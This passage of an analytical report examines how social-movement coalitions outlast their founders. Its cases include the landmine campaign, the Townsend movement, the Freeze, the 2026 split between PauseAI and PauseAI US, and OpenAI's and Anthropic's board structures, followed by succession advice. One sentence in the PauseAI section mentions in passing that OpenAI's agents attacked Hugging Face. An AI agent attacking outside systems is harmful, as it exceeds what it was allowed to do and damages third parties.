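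Williams stopped coordinating the campaign in early 1998 and became one of its ambassadors. She could still speak in public for the cause, while Bernstein dealt with the member organisations. The timing helped, because the main demand had become law and the work was shifting to persuading more governments to join the treaty, checking whether those that had joined were destroying their stockpiles, and pressing for help for survivors.

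The campaign's members created Landmine Monitor, which has published reports on governments' compliance since 1999. The monitoring gave supportive governments something to fund every year and the coalition a task that did not depend on Williams. The campaign later merged with a similar coalition against cluster munitions. Zald and Ash would have expected an organisation with one specific goal to be at risk after winning, but the monitoring is probably an important reason this one lasted.

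Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the treaty, which affects how much weight to put on the change of coordinator. Richard Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argued that campaigners changed what governments thought acceptable in war. Other accounts give more credit to officials in Canada, Norway and a few other countries, who moved the negotiations out of a United Nations forum where any major power could block them. Those governments remained committed after 1998, whoever coordinated the campaign.

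More than 160 countries eventually joined the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. Williams had stopped coordinating the campaign 27 years earlier, so her departure is very unlikely to be the reason.

### The Townsend movement and its vitamins

Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed in 1933 that the government pay everyone over sixty $200 a month, provided they stopped working and spent the money within thirty days. A tax on business transactions would fund the payments. Economists thought the plan impossible, but older people who had lost their savings in the Depression formed thousands of local clubs to support it. At its height in the mid-1930s, the movement had about two million members.

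Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. The pensions it created were far smaller than those Townsend had proposed and did not start immediately, but the government had accepted responsibility for the elderly. In 1936 a congressional committee investigated the movement's finances, and Robert Clements, Townsend's co-founder and the organisation's manager, resigned. Townsend stayed as leader until his death in 1960.

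Sheldon Messinger studied the Townsend organisation after its movement lost momentum, in a 1955 article. By the early 1950s the organisation had lost more than nine-tenths of its members. Its leaders still called for the pension but put increasing effort into raising money to keep the organisation going. They sold vitamins and other products under the Townsend name, so members increasingly served as customers. Local clubs survived mainly by holding card games and other social events, and some members objected when anyone tried to bring politics back in.

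Messinger concluded that the leaders of a declining movement tend to put the survival of its organisation before its purpose. Zald and Ash later used the Townsend movement as an example of a becalmed organisation. Townsend was still leading the movement when this happened, so a successor was not to blame. His continued presence may have helped to hold the remaining members together even as the purpose faded.

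Messinger thought the movement declined mainly because Social Security and wartime prosperity had made the original problem less urgent, and because competing groups offered the elderly other ways to press for help. The sociologist Edwin Amenta, in *When Movements Matter* (2006), gives more weight to the leaders' decisions. The scandal over its finances and Townsend's support for a minor presidential candidate in 1936 hurt the movement, but it recovered some strength in the late 1930s. Amenta also argues that pressure from the clubs helped make pensions more generous. So a movement can do some good without getting what it asks for, and it may lose members partly because its pressure worked.

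### The Freeze with Randall Forsberg still active

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign built a coalition around it. The demand was simple enough to put on a local ballot, and PauseAI's call for a pause in AI development is similarly simple. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze, although the region also supported Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze. Randy Kehler, who had organised that vote, became the campaign's first national coordinator.

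*Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) compares the Freeze with two earlier American peace campaigns, using their records and interviews. Kleidman, who had been active in the Freeze, estimated that it had 1,800 local chapters and between 45,000 and 72,000 volunteers. The founders had planned a small national clearinghouse to help the chapters, but grants and large donations raised the clearinghouse's budget to $1.3 million a year and its staff to 25.

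In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution. Reagan won re-election in 1984, foundations and major donors stopped giving, and the national organisation shrank quickly. It merged in 1987 with SANE, an older peace group, and the combined organisation took the name Peace Action in 1993. Forsberg kept working for the cause throughout these years.

Writers on the campaign agree on when it declined but not on why. Kleidman reports that Pam Solo (1988) and David Meyer (1990) complained that the staff let Democratic politicians take over the issue, after which volunteers had less to do. Meyer and others also argued that wealthy sponsors with ties to the Democratic Party made the campaign more moderate. Kleidman accepts part of this but points out that outside money also paid for organisers who trained local volunteers.

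He also blamed the campaign's structure. The national office gave local chapters a lot of freedom and asked for little in return, and many could not or would not contribute money. This arrangement helped the campaign spread quickly but left the office dependent on donors who lost interest after 1984. Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman (1989) had found a similar tension in the John Birch Society, an American right-wing group. Activists who work on local projects may resent sending money to a national office, and donors to the national office may not want to do local work.

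Many local groups remained strong as the national office declined, and some grew. The Weber-Michels model fits this poorly because officials had not taken control from the volunteers. If anything, the national office had too little authority to hold the coalition together after a defeat.

The two older campaigns help explain why. The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936–1937 had a national and regional staff of up to 200, funded mainly by a few wealthy Quaker families. It had nearly 1,700 chapters, but most consisted of one or two people who carried out the national office's plans, and all of them disappeared when the leaders closed the campaign. SANE started in 1957 to campaign against atomic weapons tests. After the United States signed a limited test ban treaty in 1963, contributions almost stopped, although underground tests continued. A few paid staff and surviving chapters kept SANE going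 until the Freeze joined it in 1987.

The Freeze and SANE both lost support after politicians met part of their demands. SANE's supporters got a treaty that ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but Freeze supporters got only a nonbinding vote. Political defeat therefore probably hurt the Freeze more than its supporters' satisfaction did. A coalition can keep its supporters after a partial success by asking for something else they want, but it has to agree on the new demand before they leave.

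### What the five cases can support

The SCLC, Pugwash and the landmine campaign all survived a change of leader, while support fell most steeply in the Townsend movement and the Freeze, whose founding figures stayed. A leader's departure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a collapse. However, Townsend had lost his business partner just as his movement ran into trouble, and Kehler stopped coordinating the Freeze in the mid-1980s, so someone who believes that managers matter more than famous founders could count both cases as changes of leader.

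Coalitions seem to have lost more when they relied more on one person. Donors, the public and his deputies were loyal to King himself, and naming a successor did not transfer that loyalty. Pugwash's contacts were spread among scientists in many countries, and the landmine campaign's members had their own staff and money. This fits the idea of founder dependence, but King's murder also left no time for a handover, which the other two coalitions had. Since his was the only sudden death among the three cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of his importance from the effect of how he died.

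New work may also have helped the landmine campaign, which had a treaty to monitor. The Townsend leaders had only a pension plan that fewer and fewer people thought they needed. The leaders' skill explains only part of this difference, since a treaty creates continuing duties, unlike a failed proposal.

These cases are also unusually famous, as King, Russell, Rotblat and Williams all won Nobel prizes. Very few coalition conveners are as well known, and those who are can be harder to replace but also leave a stronger reputation for others to use. Historians mostly write about organisations that achieved something or lasted long enough to keep archives, so failures are easy to miss, as they are in AI safety groups' own announcements. The survival of all three coalitions here is therefore no evidence that most coalitions survive.

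The Townsend movement and the Freeze were chosen for this comparison because they declined with their founders present, so they can't show how often that happens. A better study would start with every coalition formed in a given period, including those that failed immediately, as Haveman and Khaire tried to do with magazines. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo (1995) came closer to this for American peace groups at the end of the Cold War by asking which organisations in a declining movement survived.

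## What happened to PauseAI after its founder handed over?

PauseAI campaigns for a single demand through local chapters, much as the nuclear Freeze did. Its founder handed over the job of chief executive in late 2025. About nine months later, PauseAI publicly broke with the leaders of PauseAI US, an American organisation with almost the same name. The disagreement began before the new chief executive was appointed, although the timing of the break makes him look responsible. The similar names made the disagreement hard to ignore.

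### A new chief executive from the French chapter

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In February 2024, PauseAI set up a Dutch foundation with Meindertsma as its contact. By September 2025, PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. That month it announced funding from the Future of Life Institute, a much larger nonprofit, and advertised four paid posts, including leaders for its British and French chapters.

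Maxime Fournes, the new chief executive, was a machine learning engineer before he joined PauseAI in November 2023. He ran the French chapter, whose protests had been covered in about 30 French press articles. PauseAI introduced him in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* around the start of December 2025 and named Clémence Peyrot, who had managed campaigns for an animal advocacy group, as his replacement in France. Meindertsma, the founder, chairs the three-member board, so PauseAI has both a continuing founder and an inside successor, the combination that did best in Bridgespan's study of nonprofits.

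Under Fournes, PauseAI has kept its demand for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its last change to the wording was a small one in September 2025, before the handover, when it dropped the word "temporary" because some readers thought it implied a short pause.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a fundraising post from about the middle of 2026, da Rui and Fournes argued that some politicians already accepted the danger but wouldn't act until voters pressed them to. PauseAI would organise those voters and leave the drafting of laws to policy groups. They drew on Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who held that a movement needs concerned citizens, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance,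 and "change agents" who organise the public. They saw PauseAI as a change agent. They thought a movement needed rebels too, but ruled out alliances with anyone they expected to foster violence.

Fournes was already working with other groups. In February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of several AI companies with Pull the Plug, a new campaign whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. "We do not agree on everything," Fournes told the marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

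### What the charter could enforce

In a charter dated 26 March 2026, PauseAI (2026) described itself as a federation whose groups share a mission, values and a message but keep "significant local autonomy". The charter sets three tiers of group, based on how established and accountable each is. A local group can be informal, but needs approval from the head of its country chapter or from PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To be recognised as a chapter, a group must have shown that it can run sustained campaigns, maintain a core team and uphold PauseAI's standards. Chapters get more support in return for taking on more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

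These rules work on groups that need something from the central organisation. A few volunteers in a new city need the website so people can find them, and may want a small grant to print flyers. The British chapter also depended on the central organisation for money. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI could fund the chapter only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had no funding after that. PauseAI US needed much less from the central organisation.

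| | New local group | PauseAI UK | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Local volunteers | A director in a national chapter | Its own founder |
| Money | Small grants from the centre | The centre, until June 2026 | Its own donors |
| What the centre could withdraw | Approval, resources and website listing | Recognition, support and funding | Website listing and public endorsement |

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist and longtime organiser in the effective altruism movement, led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023. *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an Inside View interview from that period, describes her as running the Pause AI movement in the US. She then founded PauseAI US as a separate nonprofit. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held to raise money, she listed a team of three, including herself.

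A later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, put PauseAI US's budget at $440,000 and its target for 2026 at $1 million. PauseAI, the international body, had run on less than $600,000 over three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. PauseAI US therefore probably had more to spend than the organisation that was supposed to coordinate it. Even if Elmore had accepted the whole charter, a threat from PauseAI to withhold support would have had little effect on her.

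A charter alone also cannot take a name away from an organisation with its own legal existence, donors and website. That usually requires a trade mark, or a licence the organisation has agreed to. But PauseAI could tell the public that PauseAI US did not speak for it.

### The withdrawal of September 2026

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI told supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership" and looked forward to working with its supporters, including those in the United States. The date is approximate, based on someone in the online debate that followed treating 4 September as the present. Shapira links to a copy of the email in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. PauseAI had not rejected the American leaders' volunteers, who had to decide for themselves which organisation to support.

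PauseAI said it objected to attacks on people's character. It was willing to criticise what people at AI companies do, but wrote that "we do not make humans the problem". It considered character attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and thought the movement could not win by vilifying people it hoped to bring into talks. PauseAI had taken a similar position that spring, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The title of PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* states the belief behind this position, and in a statement on the attack, PauseAI (2026) promised to keep its community spaces moderated.

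Elmore believes it is wrong to work for or defend the companies trying to build superintelligence. In June 2026 she told Liron Shapira, a debate show host who supports PauseAI US, that she had called a researcher a sellout for joining Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. On X she wrote that there was no "right" way to deliver this criticism, because people who don't want to hear it are doing wrong. On this view, a polite version would be easier to ignore.

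Elmore has also published an essay on infighting. According to its title, the Judean People's Front "should not just get along with" the People's Front of Judea, a joke about the feuding rebels in the film *Life of Brian*. She evidently doesn't think two groups should overlook their differences just because they have similar names and goals.

PauseAI's distinction between actions and character is hard to apply. If a campaigner says that a researcher is knowingly helping to build something that could kill everyone, she is describing an action, but most people will hear a judgement of the researcher's character. Calling someone a sellout isn't violence, so nonviolence is a weak reason to forbid it. PauseAI had a better argument, which was that insults might drive away allies.

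Elmore's approach is risky because people inside AI companies can greatly help a campaign against them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, and both organisations almost immediately reached a much larger audience. One resignation isn't enough to show whether moral pressure makes others more likely, as Elmore could argue, or whether people leave more readily for a movement that hasn't insulted them, as PauseAI could reply.

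The other evidence is anecdotal. During the debate over the letter, one person wrote that they had hesitated to join PauseAI's British chapter because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. A supporter of Elmore wrote that her bluntness made it easier for him to speak out. Both effects are plausible, and a campaign could gain committed activists while losing cautious allies. To compare the effects, PauseAI and PauseAI US would need to know who had stayed away, which is difficult because those people rarely write to say so.

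### Why the two organisations split

Fournes had been chief executive for about nine months when the letter went out, so the change of leader may have caused the break. His interest in broad alliances fits that explanation. He had also come from a national chapter, and may have seen how the American organisation's reputation affected chapters elsewhere. Meindertsma and Elmore were both founders and had been there since 2023, and any informal understanding between them would not have passed automatically to him.

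But Meindertsma, the founder, still chaired the three-member board and could probably have stopped the letter if he had strongly opposed it. It therefore seems unlikely that Fournes, the new chief executive, overturned Meindertsma's policy against his wishes. Fournes may have affected the timing more than the decision itself. Under him, PauseAI wrote down what it expected of its chapters and began asking donors for larger sums, and both changes made it harder to leave its relationship with PauseAI US vague.

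The disagreement about methods was older. According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Elmore made her "sellout" remark in November 2025, around the time of the handover. She had also fallen out with many effective altruists well before the letter. In her funding appeal, she wrote that she no longer considered herself one, and that moderators of their online forum had reprimanded her for being upset about "many of you being the problem". Fournes did not create this conflict, but if it already existed in 2025, it can't alone explain why PauseAI waited until September 2026.

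PauseAI's values could also have supported either side. PauseAI lists honesty among them and promises not to "sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable". Elmore could fairly claim to be doing that, and PauseAI could answer that honesty about the danger doesn't require insults. A chapter leader would have had trouble predicting from the list of values alone which side the centre would take.

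The shared name best explains why a disagreement about tone became a public break. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the more confrontational group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. PauseAI told readers that it was not behind the protest and expressed "a huge amount of respect" for people who took such action. It had no need to disown him, because he wasn't using its name. Pull the Plug also had a different name and approach, and PauseAI marched beside it. By da Rui and Fournes's own theory, a movement needs some rebels, so their difficulty may have been less with Elmore's confrontational style than with her using it under PauseAI's name.

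This comparison is imperfect because a hunger striker puts himself at risk and need not insult anyone, whereas PauseAI objected to how Elmore treated other people. PauseAI might have condemned the same remarks from a group with a different name, but it would have had less reason to write to all its own supporters about them.

PauseAI had also given mixed messages about its relationship with PauseAI US. After Fournes took over, its website listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters and presented PauseAI US as part of a centrally coordinated network. Yet da Rui and Fournes began their appeal to donors by noting that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". One reader replied that public perception did not work that way, because anything good one organisation did would reflect well on the other. By the same reasoning, anything bad that one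 did would damage the other's reputation.

Some people in the debate suspected that PauseAI broke with Elmore to please funders. PauseAI did need money, since da Rui and Fournes had warned that its funds would run out in October 2026. Another reader of their appeal had urged them to be more open about the American organisation while asking for donations. If large donors raised the same concern in private, the shared name could have cost PauseAI money, but one reader's comment doesn't establish that they did.

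A long-standing disagreement probably became intolerable because outsiders held each organisation responsible for the other. The attack on Altman's home probably made this worse, because journalists began asking questions about every group that opposed AI development. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), a *Fortune* article about those questions, has a photograph of Elmore at the top. A different chief executive might have waited longer or written a milder letter, but would have faced the same problem.

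Separate names would have been the obvious remedy, but neither organisation had much reason to change its own. If PauseAI renamed itself, more than a dozen national groups would lose the recognition they had built up, and the organisation it had just criticised would keep the name. If PauseAI US did so, Elmore would take on the burden of solving someone else's problem. One person in the debate suggested that a funder could strike a deal in which Elmore gave up the name and started a new organisation with a more combative one. The two sides could have agreed on something like this far more easily in 2023, when the name had little value. The landmine campaign avoided the problem because its members kept their own names.

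### How Stop AI dealt with its co-founders

Stop AI also began with a disagreement inside PauseAI. Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil resistance, which the group did not allow (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). They helped start Stop AI under its own name. Because they neither used PauseAI's name nor claimed to speak for it, the two campaigns could pursue different tactics without a formal break.

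Stop AI's Kirchner later allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and he then disappeared. Goldman writes that Stop AI lost its momentum afterwards. In April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI said on X that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence.

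PauseAI could not remove Elmore, because she ran a different organisation and answered to her own board and donors. Stop AI could remove its co-founders because they were members, but doing so didn't end their public association with the group. The following April, Stop AI still had to explain that the two men were no longer members, and Goldman returned to the events of 2025 in an account of the group. The remaining leaders could state their commitment to nonviolence, but they could not stop journalists from connecting the group with the co-founders it had removed.

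Stop AI's rule was also clearer than PauseAI's. Most people can tell whether someone has proposed giving up nonviolence, but they will disagree about when harsh criticism becomes an attack on character. A group that expels people for breaking a principle will find it easier to stay together if its members can tell when someone has broken it.

### After the letter

Both organisations were still using the PauseAI name in October 2026. In her later interview with Shapira, Elmore was careful to call her organisation PauseAI US and said there were "other PauseAIs in other countries". If PauseAI had a legal right to the name in America, it had not yet used that right to stop her. In the same interview she objected that the public behaviour of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, alienated people she needed to reach. PauseAI had made a similar complaint about her, which suggests that both sides accept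 that one prominent person can damage a whole cause.

During the debate over the letter, one participant predicted that PauseAI US might shut down for lack of money. It was at least active that autumn, bringing volunteers to Washington soon after Coxon resigned to meet the staff of their representatives in Congress. Elmore said the offices had become far more receptive and wanted details of possible legislation. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, reported the same change from his own calls. Neither is a neutral witness, and both credit the change to Coxon's warning, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether Elmore's style works.

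PauseAI grew too. It had groups in 15 countries by late 2025, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, and in 17 by October 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. People kept joining after the break with Elmore, but news of this kind would have brought in volunteers whoever was chief executive, so the figures can't show that Fournes succeeded or that the break helped.

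PauseAI's finances, however, were weaker than its membership figures suggest. Its move to paid staff in 2025 had depended on the grant from the Future of Life Institute. When readers asked about the October deadline, Fournes replied that a large donation should extend it by two months, to about December 2026. He was confident of finding more money, but planned to return to a volunteer-run structure if he could not. That would leave PauseAI with a much weaker centre just as thousands of people were looking for a way to help. Chapters with their own donors, possibly including PauseAI US, would find it easiest to carry on.

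## Which rules and structures help an organisation outlast its founder?

PauseAI and PauseAI US would have found it easier to agree on separate names before they fell out. Other protective arrangements are also easiest to agree on when nobody expects to need them. The evidence for most of these arrangements comes from interviews and single cases, so an organisation choosing among them has to think about which loss each would prevent.

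### A board that can disagree with the founder

An independent board helps an organisation keep making decisions after its founder resigns. Board members who don't owe her their seats can appoint a successor, tell funders who is in charge, and settle disputes that she used to settle.

Bridgespan's researchers, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that boards of founder-led nonprofits often failed to review the founder's performance, oversaw programmes and finances poorly, and were too close to the founder. At one education nonprofit, the founder used board meetings to tell members how well everything was going. The next leader inherited operational problems that the board had never heard of, and a board with no practice in supporting a chief executive. Family Promise, a charity for homeless families, recruited new board members and got the board to discuss important issues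 before its founder handed over.

The organisations with the most successful transitions had fixed problems with their boards first. This doesn't prove that the fixes helped, since well-run charities may be good at both fixing boards and changing leaders. But a board that hears only from the founder will struggle to judge or advise a successor.

A small board can easily lose its independence from the founder. On a three-member board that includes her, she needs only one ally to block her own removal, and on a five-member board she needs two. AI safety groups also recruit board members from a small circle of people who know each other. A group that can't find five outsiders can still appoint a chair who isn't the founder and have the board meet without her once or twice a year. Bridgespan's interviews suggest that boards often wait until a founder is in serious trouble before they act, and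 a yearly review would give them a chance to act sooner.

### An emergency succession plan

An emergency plan ensures that someone has the authority to act if the leader leaves suddenly. For the invented twelve-person institute, two pages would be enough. The plan would name the deputy as acting director, name a backup, and state who can sign payments and who phones the foundation on the first day. It would list the dean who lends the rooms and the friend who arranges early access to models. It would also list what the acting director may not do without the board's approval, such as signing a contract to sell tests.

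A succession plan should cover suspension and illness as well as death. At the Future of Humanity Institute, nobody could act for the director during his seven-month suspension. A unit inside a larger body needs its host to sign the plan, because only the host can appoint a replacement.

Naming a successor may not be enough to hold an organisation together. Martin Luther King's chosen successor had a clear right to lead the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, but donors and deputies still drifted away.

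Plans also go out of date, especially when the named deputy has left. Drawing on more than 35 consulting projects, Bridgespan advises boards to discuss succession every year, partly because a routine discussion feels less personal to the founder. This takes a board perhaps an hour. The founder can test the plan more strictly by taking a month off without answering messages, since anything that stops working during that month is missing from the plan.

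### A deputy who would stay

Suppose that a leader has an 8 per cent chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that she leaves within ten years is:

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

A board that treats her departure as a remote possibility is therefore more likely than not to face it within a decade.

If a leader and her deputy each have an 8 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both leave that year is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent. If the deputy instead follows the leader out half the time, the chance is 0.08 × 0.5, or 4 per cent, about six times as high. If the organisation fills each vacancy with a similar person, its chance of losing both in the same year at least once over ten years is about 6 per cent in the first case and about 33 per cent in the second.

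A staff list may not show which deputies are closely tied to the founder, but such a deputy protects the organisation less than an independent one, because whatever removes the founder may remove her too. She may resign in protest at the founder's dismissal, join the founder's next project, or share the founder's loss of faith in the work. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, the conceptual researchers had come to share their director's doubts, and his two successors came from other teams.

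The constant 8 per cent is a simplification. Bridgespan found that founders of American nonprofits were most likely to leave around the ten-year mark and again after 25 years. If AI safety groups follow that pattern, the many founded since 2021 will first be most likely to lose their founders in the early 2030s. Start-up founders tend to leave sooner, so the pattern may not hold.

A board can make a deputy less dependent on the founder by approving her appointment and pay itself, and by hearing from her directly. At BELL, an American education nonprofit, founder Earl Phalen spent several years preparing Tiffany Cooper Gueye to succeed him. He gave her harder assignments, promoted her to run field operations, and introduced her to the board and funders. After she took over, the board chair mentored her. Eight years later, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, her successor also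 came from inside after years of preparation. The second handover is better evidence than the first, because BELL had kept up the practice under a leader who wasn't its founder.

An organisation with co-leaders is even better prepared to lose a leader, as Rethink Priorities was, but after one leaves, it depends on the other. A group of five can rarely afford a second leader or a full-time deputy, but it can ask a researcher to spend a day a week learning the director's job.

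### Fixed terms

A fixed term gives everyone a date to prepare for and means the board doesn't have to tell a founder that she has stayed too long. Rick Wartzman, the founding director of the Drucker Institute, thought that after about ten years a leader "starts to do a disservice to the organization".

The evidence on timing comes from studies that didn't examine fixed terms. Spanish newspapers became more likely to survive after changing executives, which suggests that some executives had stayed too long. But Norwegian start-ups suffered most when the founder died within the first seven years. A three-year limit at a new institute could force its founder out when her departure would do the most damage, so a first term of seven to ten years looks safer.

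Boards can also waive a term limit, particularly for a founder they admire. One remedy is a term that ends unless the board votes to renew it. The founder's last year may still be difficult, because a funder considering a three-year grant has to guess who will spend most of it. Naming her successor a year before she leaves would help. Board members need terms too, ending in different years so that the people who remember past decisions don't all leave together.

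### Sharing funders and holding reserves

An organisation can keep a funder's trust from resting on the founder alone by bringing her deputy to every important meeting and having the deputy write some of the reports. This is starting to work when the funder makes a decision after talking to the deputy alone. It fails if the funder keeps phoning the founder after she leaves, or if the deputy leaves with her.

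Reserves keep an organisation running while funders learn to trust a new leader. Suppose an institute spends $200,000 a month, two-thirds of it from one foundation, and the founder resigns with eight months left on the grant. The board takes five months to find a director, and the foundation wants six months to judge her before renewing. The grant then runs out three months before the foundation decides, leaving a gap of about $400,000. If a deputy could take over at once, the foundation would decide before the grant ran out. Preparing a deputy can therefore reduce the reserve an organisation needs.

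A transition has its own costs, including search fees, coaching, severance, and two salaries while the old and new leaders overlap. The Drucker Institute used its reserves to pay Wartzman as an adviser for more than a year. His successor, Zach First, told Bridgespan that the money had "bought" them both a year to settle into their new roles.

Money helps only if the successor can spend it. The Future of Humanity Institute never spent a large part of its biggest grant because of a hiring freeze. A reserve made up of grants for the founder's own projects may be just as useless after she leaves, so the reserve should be unrestricted money in an account the organisation controls.

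Most small groups can't save $400,000, but a funder could hold a shared reserve for them and promise every grantee up to six months of extra support after a change of leader. A funder with 30 grantees, each with an 8 per cent yearly chance of losing its leader, should expect two or three departures a year. A fund of $2 million could give $400,000 to each of five groups, which would be enough in about 97 years out of 100. If all 30 groups saved separately, they would need $12 million.

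That saving depends on leaders leaving for separate reasons. If an AI company or a new government institute hired eight of them in one summer, the fund would run out. A transition grant can also keep open a group that ought to close, so it should last only long enough for the funder to judge the successor fairly.

### Rules for coalitions

A coalition's convener often decides who belongs, who may speak for everyone, and when a disagreement has gone too far. Written rules let members decide these things without the convener. Among the pro-choice coalitions Suzanne Staggenborg studied, those between formal organisations lasted longer, though their paid staff may have mattered as much as their rules.

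**Membership rules** set out who can join, who admits them and what members owe one another. When the convener leaves, these rules prevent a dispute over which groups have a say in choosing her replacement. If they require too much paperwork, volunteer groups will not join.

**Decision rules** matter more once nobody is there to broker agreement. Suppose ten members each independently have a 90 per cent chance of supporting a public statement. If all ten must agree, the statement will pass only about 35 per cent of the time. If seven are enough, it will pass about 99 per cent of the time. A good convener could achieve unanimity by talking to the doubtful member beforehand, so a coalition may not notice how hard its rule is to satisfy until she has gone. Under majority voting, however, an outvoted member may leave.

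**Exit rules** settle who keeps the shared money and mailing list, how much notice a departing member must give, and who decides disputes. The convener shouldn't decide them, because a dispute may be about her.

**Name licences** protect a coalition's reputation. A central body owns the name as a trade mark and lets members use it as long as they follow stated rules. PauseAI's charter did not give it this control over PauseAI US.

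An organisation that licenses its name to members must also check how they behave. In 2010 an American appeals court ruled that the Freecycle Network, whose local groups give away unwanted goods, had lost its trade marks because it had not controlled how those groups used them. A coalition that wants to give chapters complete freedom would do better to let them choose separate names from the start.

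### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

All these rules work only if people accept the decisions made under them. OpenAI's board tested this in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had the legal power to dismiss him, whatever investors wanted.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the five days that followed. The board removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as its chairman but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

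On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. By 22 November Altman and Brockman were back. Of the directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor joined the board as chair and Larry Summers as a director.

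The directors could remove Altman but could not make the staff work for his replacement. If everyone who signed the letter threatening to quit had left, the board would have controlled a company of about thirty people. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable, because employees could leave without losing their income or their colleagues.

The letter is a poor measure of personal loyalty, though. Employees expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. The board had also told them very little. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but had moved quickly, without warning important partners or holding a full inquiry. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. More preparation might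 have persuaded some staff to stay, but it is impossible to know how many.

The board's legal power was not enough for it to get its way, and people still disagree about whether the outcome was good. If the directors were right about Altman, money and staff pressure defeated the one body meant to restrain him, but if they were wrong, the staff prevented a serious mistake.

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. That May the board set up a safety and security committee that included him, and he left it in September. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's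 safety committee can halt a model's release.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at every AI start-up. Such a committee could notice a danger sooner. But if the OpenAI Foundation dismissed a popular chief executive, it would again need employees, investors and suppliers to accept the decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which seven people founded in 2021, gives a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that under ordinary company law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first. Advanced AI could harm people who have no contract with the company and no way to make it pay for the harm. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic lets its directors consider those people,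 and the trust is meant to represent them when it chooses directors, because otherwise nobody would.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. They hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. The Trust owns a special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can also remove them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to act through the directors it has chosen.

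The seven co-founders have a different kind of control, through a company they own. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, gives this company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

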